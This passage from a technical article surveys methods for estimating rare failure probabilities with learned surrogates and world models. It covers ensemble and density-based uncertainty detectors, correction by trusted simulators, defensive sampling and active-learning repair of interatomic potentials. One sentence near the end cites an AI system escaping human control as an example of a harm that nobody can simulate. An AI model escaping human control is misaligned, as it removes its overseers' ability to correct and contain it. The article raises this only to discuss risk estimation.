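| 5% | $1.2\times10^{-9}$ | $6.6\times10^{-3}$ |

These are worst cases, in which every error is in the same direction. But showing that the relative error is even as small as 1% is very hard for an unlikely transition. If the transition has probability $10^{-3}$, measuring that probability to within 1% takes about ten million recorded visits to the state where the transition starts.

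### Ensembles that agree and are wrong

The interval also requires a way to tell whether a state is in $U$. Disagreement within an ensemble gives some information about this. On one set of running data, Ni and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.80 between the ensemble's uncertainty and the error accumulated along simulated paths.

A correlation on ordinary data is not enough to justify the interval. If a detector misses a random half of the entries into $U$, the interval's upper end falls by about half, which is tolerable. The lower end is more sensitive to missed entries. If the detector misses only 1% of them and the model wrongly turns all of those into crashes, the lower end rises by $5\times10^{-7}$, from $2\times10^{-7}$ to $7\times10^{-7}$, which may be above the true probability.

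Ensembles can systematically miss the dangerous entries, which is the worst way for a detector to fail. Disagreement measures how much the models differ from one another, not how far they all are from reality. Kidambi and colleagues train each network with different starting weights and a different order of examples, but on the same data. If the data contain no variable for glare, a hundred camera surrogates could agree closely on a foggy, dark or clear road and all be wrong when the sun is low. The five predictions in the ANYmal model are even less independent, because they come from separate output layers on one shared network.

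The predicted spread that Yu and colleagues originally used has a different problem. It mainly measures how random the system is, and a pedestrian's movements can be very random even when we have plenty of data on them. Putting those states in $U$ would widen the interval unnecessarily. The predicted spread is also itself an extrapolation where there are no data.

In *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026) use a planner that considers, at each step, only the models in an ensemble that predict the lowest future reward, and gives the most weight to the lowest predictions. They prove that this gives a lower bound on the expected real return, provided the true dynamics are almost surely among the models in the ensemble. They call this condition "readily satisfied under typical experimental configurations", given sufficient data,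 but for a rare event those data are missing. A version for risk would give the most weight to the models that predict the highest probability of harm, and it would fail if all of them omitted the same route to harm.

An analyst who does sample from an ensemble should use one model for each entire path, as Ni and colleagues do. In the earlier problem with six levels, suppose one model gives every crossing a probability of 0.1 and another gives 0.3. The tail probabilities are $10^{-6}$ and $7.3\times10^{-4}$, and their average is $3.6\times10^{-4}$. If the simulation instead picks a model at random for each level, every crossing has an average probability of 0.2, and the result is $6.4\times10^{-5}$, nearly six times lower. The result is lower because the model with the higher probability at one level has it at every level, and switching models between levels removes this correlation.

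### Densities that rate strange inputs as likely

Another way to find $U$ is to train a network that assigns each state a probability density, and to treat low-density states as unfamiliar. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail badly. They trained a network called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of things like dogs, trucks and horses, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They report density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density.

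| Training images | Test images of the same kind | Test images of another kind |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

The network assigned higher density to the unfamiliar images in both cases. Each colour image has 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.07 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. This difference in average log density corresponds to a density ratio of about $10^{994}$ in favour of the house numbers. Two other kinds of network also assigned higher density to unfamiliar images. But a network trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to the animals and vehicles.

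Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the variance of the images. Images whose values vary less and lie near the training average can get a higher density than the training images. This is worrying for a detector of dangerous states. A camera image washed out by a low sun has little contrast, so a density network might assign it a higher density than a clear view of the road. Similarly, in the weather results, cBottle's density for the Antarctic heatwave was typical for the time of year.

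One proposed fix tests whether an input's density is typical of the training data, so that densities that are too high also count as suspicious. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tried this on small batches of images and still found hard cases. When Glow was trained on photographs of faces, images of animals and vehicles scored as even more typical than new faces, so no threshold could reject them and keep the faces. The test worked better on this pair of datasets with the other kinds of network.

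### Newer detectors

Much of the recent work reduces the computing that detectors need. *Puzzle it Out* (2026), which deals with teams of agents, predicts the next state in two ways and uses the difference as the uncertainty. One prediction combines forecasts of what each agent will observe, and the other comes from an extra network. This takes less computing than an ensemble, but both predictions are learned from the same data, so they can still make the same error, which their difference would not reveal.

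Zymla and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with different parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. The uncertainty threshold depended heavily on how much of the network they switched off, rising from 0.08 at a dropout rate of 0.1 to 0.38 at a rate of 0.8.

Zymla and colleagues mainly used uncertainty to decide how far ahead the model should predict during training. The model stopped when the ensemble's disagreement passed a threshold, and this gave better long forecasts with much less computation. But when they replayed the same prediction lengths without the uncertainty check, the forecasts were equally good. The benefit came from the schedule of prediction lengths, so it is not evidence that the threshold marks the point where predictions become unreliable. They acknowledge that the threshold has no coverage guarantee.

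They suggest that conformal prediction could provide one. This method uses held-out paths to set a threshold that a new path of the same kind exceeds with at most a chosen probability. With $n$ held-out paths, the smallest probability it can guarantee is about $1/n$, so a one-in-a-million guarantee needs about a million paths. The guarantee is also an average over ordinary paths, so it need not hold for the few that lead to harm.

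### A sampler that stays near the data

*Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design* (Brookes, Park and Listgarten, 2019) builds a support constraint into a rare-event sampler for designing proteins with unusual properties, such as very strong fluorescence. A learned predictor, called an oracle, estimates the property from the protein's sequence. The oracle can be badly wrong far from its training data, so a search for the highest prediction may end with a protein that would not fold.

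They therefore train a second network on the oracle's training sequences, which gives a density $p_0(x)$ for any sequence $x$. If $S$ is the event that the property passes the target, they aim to sample from

$$g^*(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,P(S \mid x)}{P(S)}$$

where $P(S \mid x)$ comes from the oracle. This is the ideal distribution for importance sampling, with known proteins in place of the original simulator's paths. Since $S$ is rare, they approach it in stages, like other adaptive importance samplers. Their generator $g$ starts out equal to $p_0$. At each stage, they weight every sequence it produces by $p_0(x)/g(x)$, times the oracle's probability that the sequence reaches a temporary target, then refit $g$ and raise the target.

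The ratio $p_0/g$ keeps the search near the data, because a sequence unlike any known protein gets a small weight. An earlier version of the method left this ratio out, and Brookes and colleagues recommend that version only when the oracle is certain to be unbiased. The newer version depends on the density network instead. Brookes and colleagues mention the failures that Nalisnick and colleagues found, but saw nothing similar in their own experiments.

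Staying near the data is cautious for a designer, who loses little by passing over a strange protein that would have worked. But the constraint is soft, and a rare enough target can overcome it. Suppose the oracle's prediction for familiar sequences is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target is 5. A familiar sequence then has a $2.9\times10^{-7}$ chance of reaching the target. Predictions for unfamiliar sequences are more uncertain, and with the same mean but a standard deviation of 3, the chance is 4.8%. Even if only one sequence in 100,000 is unfamiliar, 62% of the designs sampled to meet the target will be unfamiliar.

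A designer would probably discard most of those. In a risk estimate, where the event is a crash instead of the target, they should be kept. They raise the estimated probability from $2.9\times10^{-7}$ to $7.6\times10^{-7}$, because the model's predictions are more spread out where it has little data.

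## Can a trusted simulator correct the estimate?

Someone who gets a surprising result from a learned world model can rerun the case in a trusted simulator. This is a slower model, usually built on known physics, whose results serve as the reference. AI+RES already uses its emulator only to rank the runs and relies on PlaSim to determine which of them end in a heatwave. Engineers have developed several such methods, which use a surrogate to select cases and the trusted simulator to check which are failures. These methods are very good at removing spurious events, but they do much less to find routes to failure that the surrogate misses, because they rerun only the cases selected with the surrogate.

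Assume at first that the trusted simulator matches the real system, so that the event has probability $p$ in both.

### Rerunning the close calls

Li and Xiu proposed a hybrid method to correct the error in their counterexamples, where very accurate surrogates gave the wrong failure probability. They choose a threshold $c$ and sample inputs from the original distribution. If the surrogate's predicted safety margin is more than $c$ away from zero, they accept the surrogate's answer. Otherwise they run the trusted simulator and use its answer.

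The method can misclassify an input only if the predicted margin is beyond $c$ on one side of zero and the true margin is on the other side. The surrogate's error there must exceed $c$. Let $E$ be the surrogate's root-mean-square error over the original distribution. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of an error larger than $c$ is at most $E^2/c^2$. To keep the error in the failure probability below $\varepsilon$, it is therefore enough to choose

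$$c > \frac{E}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

Li and Xiu prove this for averages of any power of the error, with $\varepsilon^{1/k}$ in place of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for the $k$-th power.

The guarantee is weak for rare events because $\varepsilon$ is an absolute error. Suppose failure means that a standard normal variable exceeds 5, so $p = 2.9\times10^{-7}$, and the surrogate's margin has a root-mean-square error of 0.01. Estimating $p$ to within 10% would require a $c$ of about 59. The true margin almost never exceeds 10, so the engineer would have to rerun nearly every sample. If the engineer knew that the error never exceeded 0.01, $c = 0.01$ would be enough, and only about one sample in 34 million would need a rerun.

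Li and Xiu concede that people rarely know how accurate their surrogate is, so they offer a second version that needs no threshold. It sorts the samples by how close the predicted margin is to zero, reruns them 100 at a time, and stops when a batch leaves the estimate unchanged.

The test case was a quantity that starts at 1 and grows or decays exponentially at a random rate. It fails if it is below 0.5 at time 1, which has a probability of about 0.0035. The surrogates were polynomials of increasing degree, and the reference was a million runs of the true model.

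| Degree of surrogate | True-model runs before stopping | Error, as a share of the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 428,900 | 160% |
| 3 | 28,700 | 20% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 70% |
| 7 | 6,000 | 14% |
| 9 | 600 | 16% |
| 11 | 300 | 0 |
| 15 | 200 | 0 |

With a good surrogate, 200 or 300 runs reproduced the million-run answer exactly. With the degree-5 polynomial, the procedure stopped after 1,000 runs with an estimate that was off by 70%. The last hundred reruns hadn't changed the estimate, but many samples farther from the surrogate's boundary were still misclassified. The stopping rule tests the surrogate only near that boundary, so it can't detect errors far from it.

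### A correction factor

Dubourg, Deheeger and Sudret (2011), in *Metamodel-based importance sampling for structural reliability analysis*, estimate how far off the surrogate's total is and multiply by a correction. Their surrogate is a Gaussian process, which predicts a margin for each input $x$ and a normal distribution of uncertainty around it. Write $\pi(x)$ for the probability, under that distribution, that the margin is negative. It is close to 1 where the surrogate is sure of a failure, close to 0 where it is sure of safety, and in between where data are scarce. With $f(x)$ as the original density of the inputs, the surrogate's failure probability is the average of $\pi$:

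$$\hat{p} = \int \pi(x)\,f(x)\,dx$$

The sampler then draws inputs in proportion to $\pi(x)f(x)$. Dividing by $\hat{p}$ makes this a proper density:

$$g(x) = \frac{\pi(x)\,f(x)}{\hat{p}}$$

This is the ideal distribution for importance sampling, except that the surrogate's guess $\pi$ replaces the unknown fact of whether $x$ fails. Now let $A$ be failure in the trusted simulator. As in any importance sampling,

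$$p = \int \mathbf{1}_A(x)\,\frac{f(x)}{g(x)}\,g(x)\,dx$$

The definition of $g$ gives $f/g = \hat{p}/\pi$, and $\hat{p}$ is a constant, so

$$p = \hat{p}\times \mathbb{E}_g\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}_A(x)}{\pi(x)}\right]$$

Estimating the first factor requires only the surrogate, which takes so little compute that it can be run millions of times. The second, the correction factor, requires runs of the trusted simulator, but only on inputs that the surrogate predicts are likely to cause failure.

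The earlier model with a spurious route shows how much this can save. It has $\hat{p} = 1.1\times10^{-5}$, and 91% of what a sampler finds in it is impossible. Suppose it has no doubts, so $\pi$ is 1 for every find. An engineer reruns 200 finds in the trusted simulator and 18 turn out to be real. The correction factor is $18/200 = 0.09$, and the estimate falls to $9.9\times10^{-7}$, almost exactly the true $10^{-6}$. The relative error of the correction is

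$$\sqrt{\frac{1-0.09}{200\times0.09}} \approx 22\%$$

If the splitting run that produced $\hat{p}$ had a relative error of 15%, the two errors combine to about 27%. Plain simulation in the trusted simulator would need about 20 million runs to get a relative error of 22%.

The 200 finds have to be independent. If they all descend from ten early paths, as in the earlier splitting example, the relative error of the correction is closer to 100%. The number of reruns needed also rises with the share of spurious finds. If the true probability were $10^{-8}$ and the spurious route were unchanged, only about one find in a thousand would be real, and reaching a 22% error would take about 20,000 reruns.

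In tests by Dubourg and colleagues, the surrogates needed only small corrections. For a sum of 100 random inputs, the surrogate gave a failure probability of $1.83\times10^{-3}$, which a correction factor of 0.93 reduced to $1.70\times10^{-3}$. Their method used 2,700 runs, while plain simulation used 1.45 million and gave $1.73\times10^{-3}$. The saving was much smaller for a more realistic problem, a curved roof that might buckle under load, with a failure probability near $1.3\times10^{-4}$. There, their method needed roughly half as many runs as subset simulation, a form of splitting, for a similar relative error.

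### Both simulators need the same inputs

Rerunning a find means giving the trusted simulator the same $x$. This is simple when $x$ describes a roof's shape and materials or lists a pedestrian's movements in a driving scenario. It is harder for SDL-WXFormer, because a physics-based weather model can take the same starting state but has no input that corresponds to the emulator's noise.

The formula still works if $\pi(x)$ is the emulator's chance of a hurricane from starting state $x$, and $\mathbf{1}_A$ records whether a fresh trusted run from $x$ produces one. But if the chance from that state is one in a thousand, nearly all the trusted runs will end without a hurricane, and the correction saves little. The correction helps most when the shared inputs largely determine whether the event happens. AI+RES avoids this limitation by using the emulator to select again partway through, from states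 PlaSim has already reached.

### Missed routes stay missed

The derivation of the correction factor requires $g$ to be above zero wherever the real system can fail. If $\pi(x) = 0$ on some route to failure, the sampler never proposes that route, so the trusted simulator never checks it.

The table shows the results of applying the same 200 reruns to four models of an event with $p = 10^{-6}$. The missed route accounts for three quarters of the real probability, as before.

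| Model | $\hat{p}$ | Real finds, of 200 (expected) | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | $10^{-6}$ | 200 | $10^{-6}$ |
| Spurious route | $1.1\times10^{-5}$ | 18 | $10^{-6}$ |
| Missed route | $2.5\times10^{-7}$ | 200 | $2.5\times10^{-7}$ |
| Missed route and a spurious one that cancels it | $10^{-6}$ | 50 | $2.5\times10^{-7}$ |

In the third row, the trusted simulator confirms every find, so the correction factor is 1 with a standard error of zero, yet the estimate is four times too low. In the last row, the model's total happened to be right, and the correction makes it wrong. The corrected estimate is best read as an estimate of the probability of the routes the model can generate, which is a lower limit on $p$, apart from sampling error.

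A Gaussian process rarely gives a $\pi$ of exactly zero, so in principle the condition holds. But if the predicted margin is ten standard deviations above zero, $\pi$ is about $8\times10^{-24}$, which is effectively zero. Small but less extreme values cause a different problem, because a real failure gets a weight of $1/\pi$. Suppose $\pi = 10^{-6}$ along the missed route and each batch has 200 reruns. About one batch in 1,700 will include such a failure, and that batch's estimate will be about $1.2\times10^{-3}$, more than a thousand times too high. The other batches will give about $2.5\times10^{-7}$. The average over all batches is exactly right, although no single batch is close to the true value.

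The choice of surrogate may reduce the risk. In *A physics and data co-driven surrogate modeling method*, Xian and Wang (2023) start from a simplified physical model, add a learned correction for its errors, and then use the original model to estimate a correction factor. They apply this method to problems with about 1,000 random inputs. They hypothesize that a well-designed simplified model keeps the main features of the original. If so, the simplified model may include routes that were never in the data, although it can also leave routes out.

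### Mixing in ordinary draws

Defensive sampling addresses both the zero and the huge weights. A fraction $\eta$ of the trusted runs use inputs from the original distribution, whatever the surrogate predicts, so the sampler's density becomes

$$(1-\eta)\,g(x) + \eta\,f(x)$$

This is at least $\eta f(x)$ everywhere, so no weight can exceed $1/\eta$, and the estimate is unbiased even if $\pi(x) = 0$ for some $x$. Its variance is never higher than that of plain simulation with $\eta N$ runs.

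With $\eta = 0.1$, 20 of the 200 reruns in the spurious-route example would be ordinary draws. The expected number of real finds would fall from 18 to about 16, so the relative error would rise only slightly, from 22% to about 24%.

The protection is small too. Twenty ordinary draws have about a 1-in-67,000 chance of hitting a missed route of probability $7.5\times10^{-7}$. If one did hit it, the estimate would jump to 5%. If none of the 20 produces an event, the missed routes could still have a total probability of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. A 95% chance of seeing this route would require about 4 million ordinary draws in the trusted simulator, which is the computation the surrogate was supposed to avoid. Defensive sampling makes the mathematics valid and prevents extreme weights, but it finds rare missed routes no faster than plain simulation.

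In *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, Renganathan and Booth (2026) use a mixture like this, in which the share of ordinary draws starts at 30% and slowly shrinks. They prove that the sampling eventually covers the whole input space, so it cannot miss a failure region forever. In one test, the first five runs missed three of the four failure regions, but the method had found all four by the 45th run. The failure regions held only 0.2% of the probability, so 45 ordinary draws would have had less than a 10% chance of hitting any of them. The search must have depended mostly on the surrogate learning the shape of a smooth function of two inputs. There is much less reason to expect this to work for a world model with thousands of inputs.

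### Estimates from a few hundred trusted runs

Importance sampling can be unbiased and still be too noisy to use. *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (Booth and Renganathan, 2025), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, argues for avoiding it when trusted runs are scarce. Their method first uses trusted runs to locate the failure boundary. This stage ends once the surrogate's estimate has changed by less than the sampling error twice in a row. The method then uses the remaining runs on the samples where the surrogate is most uncertain, those with $\pi$ closest to one half, and replaces the surrogate's predictions there with the true results.

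This method resembles Li and Xiu's but chooses samples by uncertainty instead of distance from the boundary. Booth and Renganathan compared these two ways of choosing samples, along with two kinds of importance sampling, on four test functions. The failure probabilities ranged from $10^{-5}$ to $4.3\times10^{-4}$ and the budgets from 150 to 600 runs. Over 30 repetitions, the median importance sampling estimate was generally right, but the estimates varied more than those from the other methods. Choosing by uncertainty or by distance usually gave estimates that agreed, and where they differed, uncertainty was more accurate.

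They also applied the method to a simulation of air flowing around a wing, in which a single run can take half an hour. They counted a run as a failure if the wing's lift was less than three times its drag. Two repetitions with 500 runs each gave failure probabilities of $3.37\times10^{-4}$ and $3.43\times10^{-4}$. The agreement is encouraging, but both repetitions used the same kind of surrogate, so they could be wrong in the same way. A plain estimate with a 10% error would take about 17 years of computing at half an hour per run.

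The method lowers variance but can introduce bias, because it never reruns a sample that the surrogate gets wrong with low estimated uncertainty. Booth and Renganathan report a failed experiment in which they trained the first surrogate only on inputs drawn from the original distribution, then used it to choose further runs. Almost all the initial inputs were ordinary, the first fits were very poor, and the later runs could not correct them. This is directly relevant to learned world models because a model fitted to a natural record also starts with mostly ordinary data, though usually far more of it.

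In their 2026 paper, Renganathan and Booth combine importance sampling with a multifidelity estimator, which uses a cheap model and an expensive one together. It adds a correction instead of multiplying by one. Leaving out the importance weights,

$$p = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{surrogate fails}\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{trusted fails} - \text{surrogate fails}\big]$$

where "fails" counts as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In the spurious-route example, the first term is $1.1\times10^{-5}$ and the second is $-10^{-5}$. The first comes from a very large number of surrogate runs and the second from the few trusted ones.

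On four test problems with two to five inputs, this method gave more accurate estimates than the others tested. The rarest event, the failure of a shaft under bending and twisting, had a probability of $4.7\times10^{-6}$, and the estimate was close to that after fewer than 100 runs of the trusted simulator.

However, the correction probably contributed little to these results. The second term is computed at the same points used to fit the surrogate. A Gaussian process without a noise term passes exactly through its training points, so the surrogate and the trusted simulator agree there and the difference is zero, however wrong the surrogate is elsewhere. The proof that the estimate is unbiased assumes that the surrogate is fixed in advance, but here it is fitted to those same points. The estimate of the surrogate's error, the average gap between $\pi$ and the true outcome, has the same weakness.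 Holding some trusted runs back from the fitting would make both the correction and the error estimate more convincing.

### A neural network as the surrogate

Gaussian processes become hard to fit as the number of inputs grows. Cheng and Doostan (2025), in *Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, use a sampler that can work with any surrogate whose gradient a computer can calculate, including a neural network. If $\hat{m}(x)$ is the surrogate's predicted margin, they draw inputs from

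$$g(x) \propto e^{-\ell\,\tanh(\hat{m}(x))}\,f(x)$$

The tanh function limits the margin to between −1 and 1, so predicted failures become more common and no possible input gets a density of zero. The number $\ell$ controls how strongly sampling is weighted towards failures. A Langevin algorithm draws from this density by repeatedly moving an input towards predicted failures and adding noise.

In one test, the surrogate was a neural operator, a network that predicts the temperature across a material from a map of its thermal conductivity. The conductivity depended on 400 random numbers, and the network had trained on a different distribution of conductivities from the one used in the test. The trusted simulator solved the heat equation numerically. With fewer than 100 trusted runs, the method reduced the relative error from 85% to 65%. It also had a bias of about 2%, because the Langevin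 algorithm draws only approximately from $g$.

This is a modest gain on a fairly easy problem, since Cheng and Doostan mainly studied failure probabilities between 1% and 5%. The guarantee that $g$ is never zero is also weak in practice, because $g$ can still be extremely small. Margins in the heat problem are tiny, so Cheng and Doostan used $\ell = 1{,}786$. With that value, the sampler weights an input at the surrogate's failure threshold about 57 million times as heavily as one whose predicted peak temperature is 0.01 below it. More generally, their bound on the variance grows with the probability of real failures that the surrogate classes as safe.

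### When the trusted simulator is wrong or does not exist

At best, all of these methods give the probability of the event in the trusted simulator. Any errors that simulator has in the tail remain in the corrected estimate. For example, if a driving simulator and its surrogate both leave out glare, the simulator will reproduce every event found with the surrogate, and the correction factor will be 1.

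Physical tests can sometimes replace the simulator. An engineer could recreate the conditions of 200 simulated braking failures on a test track, using a real camera, and count how many times the braking actually fails. This requires that the engineer can control the inputs and stage the event safely and repeatedly.

Unprecedented social and technological harms usually meet neither condition. Nobody has a validated simulator of how a society would respond to an engineered pathogen, or of what a new kind of AI system would do after escaping human control, and nobody can run the experiments. A guardrail like the Scientist AI would need accurate probabilities for these harms. Experts could read 200 simulated catastrophes and judge which are plausible, but if one panel accepted 5 and another accepted 60, their corrected estimates would differ by a factor of twelve. Both estimates would also exclude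 the routes to catastrophe that the model left out.

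## Can the sampler's finds be used to repair the model?

Rerunning finds in a trusted simulator corrects one estimate but leaves the model as wrong as before. Each rerun is also a new piece of training data, from a region where the record has very little. Active learning uses such data to improve the model:

1. Run a sampler in the current model to generate candidate states.
2. Pick a few where the model is uncertain and an error would change the answer.
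3. Label them, which means getting the correct output from a trusted source.
4. Retrain the model on the old and new data, and start again.

The loop usually stops when the model's uncertainty stays below a threshold along the simulated paths. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) reviews more than seventy studies and finds that choosing points this way often cuts the number of trusted calculations by about a factor of ten. In one reviewed case, random selection did better because the points chosen by the loop were too extreme to be relevant.

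The six-level splitting example shows how much simulation a repair could save. In that example, the model overestimated the last three crossing probabilities, each of which was really 0.1. Suppose a trusted simulator can start from real states at those levels. A thousand short runs from each level would measure each crossing probability to within about 9%, and the product of the three to within about 16%. Plain simulation would need nearly 40 million full runs for the same precision.

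The engineer has to keep all 3,000 runs, including those that fail to cross. If the data hold 10 crossings in 100 attempts and the engineer adds only 100 confirmed crossings, the model will learn a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.1. The sampler can select which states to label, as long as the engineer keeps every outcome from those states. This problem doesn't arise for a surrogate that predicts a fixed quantity, such as an energy or a safety margin, because the label for a given input is always the same. Most published tests cover this easier case.

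### Pushing atoms towards uncertainty

Learned interatomic potentials are a good place to test the loop, because a quantum-mechanical calculation can label almost any plausible arrangement of atoms. But an ordinary simulation spends nearly all its time in familiar, low-energy arrangements. Zaverkin, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-biased molecular dynamics for learning uniformly accurate interatomic potentials*, therefore subtract the model's uncertainty $u$ from its predicted energy $E$:

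$$E_{\text{biased}}(x) = E(x) - \tau\,u(x)$$

The forces push atoms towards lower energy, so with the bias they also push towards higher uncertainty, with a strength set by $\tau$. At temperature $T$, a simulation without the bias visits arrangement $x$ in proportion to $e^{-E(x)/kT}$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. A fixed bias multiplies this by $e^{\tau u(x)/kT}$. The result is the tilted distribution from the comparison with planners, with uncertainty as the reward and $b = \tau/kT$. Weighting the samples by $e^{-\tau u(x)/kT}$ would undo the tilt, but this is unnecessary if they are only used as training data.

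*Uncertainty-driven dynamics for active learning of interatomic potentials* (Kulichenko, Barros and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar bias to acetylacetone, a molecule in which a proton can hop between two oxygen atoms. In half a nanosecond at 350 K, the proton hopped 90 times with the bias and never without it. Heating the molecule to 620 K instead of adding the bias produced 48 hops but distorted the molecule's other bonds.

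Nobody corrected for the bias, so the 90 hops are not an estimate of the real rate. The experiment did not include any retraining, but it does show what retraining could fix. The learned potential put the energy barrier to a hop at 6.3 kcal/mol, while the quantum method behind its training data gives 4.7. Reaction rates fall roughly as $e^{-\text{barrier}/kT}$, so at 350 K this error would make hops about ten times too rare. Labels from near the top of the barrier could correct the error.

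Zaverkin and colleagues ran the whole loop. They first tested it on alanine dipeptide, a small molecule with two stable shapes. The table gives the results after the loop had collected 512 arrangements.

| Simulation used to find new data | Share of possible shapes covered | Energy error (meV per atom) | Force error (eV/Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K, no bias | 58% | 30.3 | 0.149 |
| 600 K, no bias | 89% | 26.0 | 0.116 |
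| 1200 K, no bias | 97% | 1.5 | 0.055 |
| 300 K, with bias | 94% | 2.0 | 0.071 |

The bias did almost as well as extreme heat. The test data came from a simulation at 1200 K, which probably favours the hot run, and the labels came from a conventional force field instead of a quantum calculation. Heat is riskier when the potential allows bonds to break, because the molecule may fall apart.

The second test was MIL-53(Al), a porous crystal that switches between an open and a closed form. Here Zaverkin and colleagues also biased the stress, to make the crystal expand and contract. At 600 K, the average error in predicted stress on test data was 37 MPa with the bias and 91 MPa without it. It was 43 MPa when they raised the pressure instead, and 75 MPa with metadynamics, which pushes the simulation along coordinates chosen by a person. Neither test measured whether the repaired potential switches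 between forms at the right rate.

### Keeping the search away from impossible arrangements

The easiest way to find high uncertainty is to crush atoms together. Labels for such arrangements are mostly wasted, because the quantum calculation may fail to converge, and if it does converge, the huge forces can distort the training. But some physically impossible arrangements do need labels, because a learned potential can wrongly give them low energy, and they can then dominate a simulation. An arrangement is worth labelling if it has an appreciable probability under either the real system or the model, though only its probability under the model is known.

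Researchers have several ways to restrain the search. Zaverkin and colleagues calibrate the uncertainty so that it seldom underestimates the error, then stop a run when the uncertainty on any atom passes a threshold. They also got better results by not biasing the light hydrogen atoms. Kulichenko and colleagues leave the bias off for the first 14 rounds, when the model is still crude. Tan, Dietschreit and Gómez-Bombarelli (2024), in *Enhanced sampling of robust molecular datasets with uncertainty-based collective variables*, group the uncertain arrangements by similarity and label only one from each group to avoid near-duplicates.

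In *Accelerating the Training and Improving the Reliability of Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, Kang, Purcell and colleagues (2024) select each arrangement of atoms with a probability equal to the product of two factors. The first rises towards 1 as the uncertainty climbs past two standard deviations above its average. The second is 1 for ordinary energies, but once the energy is more than one standard deviation above average, this factor falls about 7.5-fold with each further standard deviation.

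The energy in the second factor comes from the model being repaired, so a false low-energy state passes the filter easily, while a real state to which the model wrongly assigns a very high energy will probably be rejected. The filter is therefore better suited to removing spurious events than to finding missed routes.

### A missed event and a false one

Kang and colleagues trained potentials for 112 materials, and all of them had small errors on test data. Ten of the potentials still needed several rounds of repair because they were missing a real state or included a spurious one.

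Defects form spontaneously but rarely in copper iodide at room temperature. The first training set contained none, and the potential trained on it never produced one in 30 simulations of one nanosecond each. After five rounds of the loop, the potential's energies along the path to a defect matched the quantum calculation. The quantum simulations were too short to show how often defects form, so Kang and colleagues checked the frequency against another learned potential, which they treated as the ground truth. This is a reasonable test of the method, but it doesn't establish the rate in copper iodide.

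The potential for silver gallium selenide had the opposite fault, producing a defect that the quantum calculation rules out. Training on 300 arrangements drawn at random from a quantum simulation did not remove the defect. Kang and colleagues then ran the loop with three measures of uncertainty. With two of them, the false defect happened not to appear during the search, so the loop never corrected it. The loop did remove it with the third measure, but only in the rounds when a simulation reached it.

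That repair increased the potential's average error on ordinary arrangements, although it stayed below half a meV per atom. Anyone choosing among the three potentials by test score would have picked one that still had the fault. The repaired potential then ran for a total of 30 nanoseconds without a false defect. This puts the rate of false defects below about one per 10 nanoseconds with 95% confidence, but doesn't rule out much rarer false events.

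### Following the sampler to the failure boundary

When the goal is to estimate a failure probability, uncertainty matters most where it could change a safe prediction into a failure, so Gao and Karniadakis focus their repair there. In each round, as their importance sampler moves towards the event, they draw 10,000 candidates from its current distribution and label about 70. They favour candidates that have a predicted safety margin close to zero and differ from the points already labelled. They then retrain the surrogate on the new labels and use it to move the sampler again.

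They also bound the error of the final estimate. Let $e_g$ be the surrogate's root-mean-square error over the sampler's distribution $g$. The surrogate misclassifies an input only if its error there is at least as large as the true margin. So for any $t$, a misclassified input either has a margin within $t$ of zero or an error above $t$. If the chance of drawing a margin within $t$ of zero is at most $Ct^\kappa$, then

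$$P_g(\text{misclassified}) \le C\,t^{\kappa} + \frac{e_g^2}{t^2}$$

Choosing the best $t$ makes the right-hand side proportional to $e_g^{2\kappa/(\kappa+2)}$. The full bound is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat{p}_N - p| \;\le\; C'\,e_g^{\,2\kappa/(\kappa+2)} + \frac{\hat{p}}{\sqrt{N}}\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far $g$ is from the ideal distribution for the surrogate. The first term is a limit on model error and the second on sampling error. If margins are spread evenly around zero, then $\kappa = 1$, and the surrogate must become 1,000 times more accurate to make the first term 100 times smaller. The constant $C'$ also grows with the largest weight $f/g$. If the sampler abandons a route to failure, that weight can be enormous and the bound becomes useless.

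Gao and Karniadakis tested the method on three problems with 100 random inputs each.

| Problem | Reference probability | Repair near the boundary | Repair at random points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion through an uneven material | $1.39\times10^{-4}$ | $1.35\times10^{-4}$ | $1.09\times10^{-4}$ |
| Heating by a random source | $5.93\times10^{-5}$ | $5.86\times10^{-5}$ | $2.2\times10^{-5}$ |
| Heat conduction in a plate | $7.63\times10^{-5}$ | $7.57\times10^{-5}$ | $4.39\times10^{-5}$ |

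They report about 220 trusted runs per estimate, against about 4,200 for importance sampling with the trusted model throughout. But their 50 repetitions shared one initial training set of 512 runs, and the 220 includes only a fiftieth of it. A single estimate would need about 720 runs, so the reduction is about sixfold rather than nineteenfold. The scatter between repetitions also leaves out the variation that different initial training sets would cause.

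A rival method did much worse on the diffusion problem because of its stopping rule. It stops once a Gaussian process predicts a margin at least two standard deviations from zero for every sample. The process met this condition after its first 220 runs, while classifying every sample as safe, so the estimate was zero. Gao and Karniadakis instead compare the sampler's current target with the surrogate's failure region, but this rule also depends only on the surrogate. They also chose the number of clusters in the sampler to match the number of main failure regions, which nobody would know for a new system.

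### Refocusing the data already in hand

Sometimes no new labels are available. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, retrain the model on its existing data with different weights. They work on design problems like the protein search described earlier, where a sampler moves away from the training distribution $f$ to a new distribution $g$. Each time it moves, they weight every training example by $g(x)/f(x)$, because

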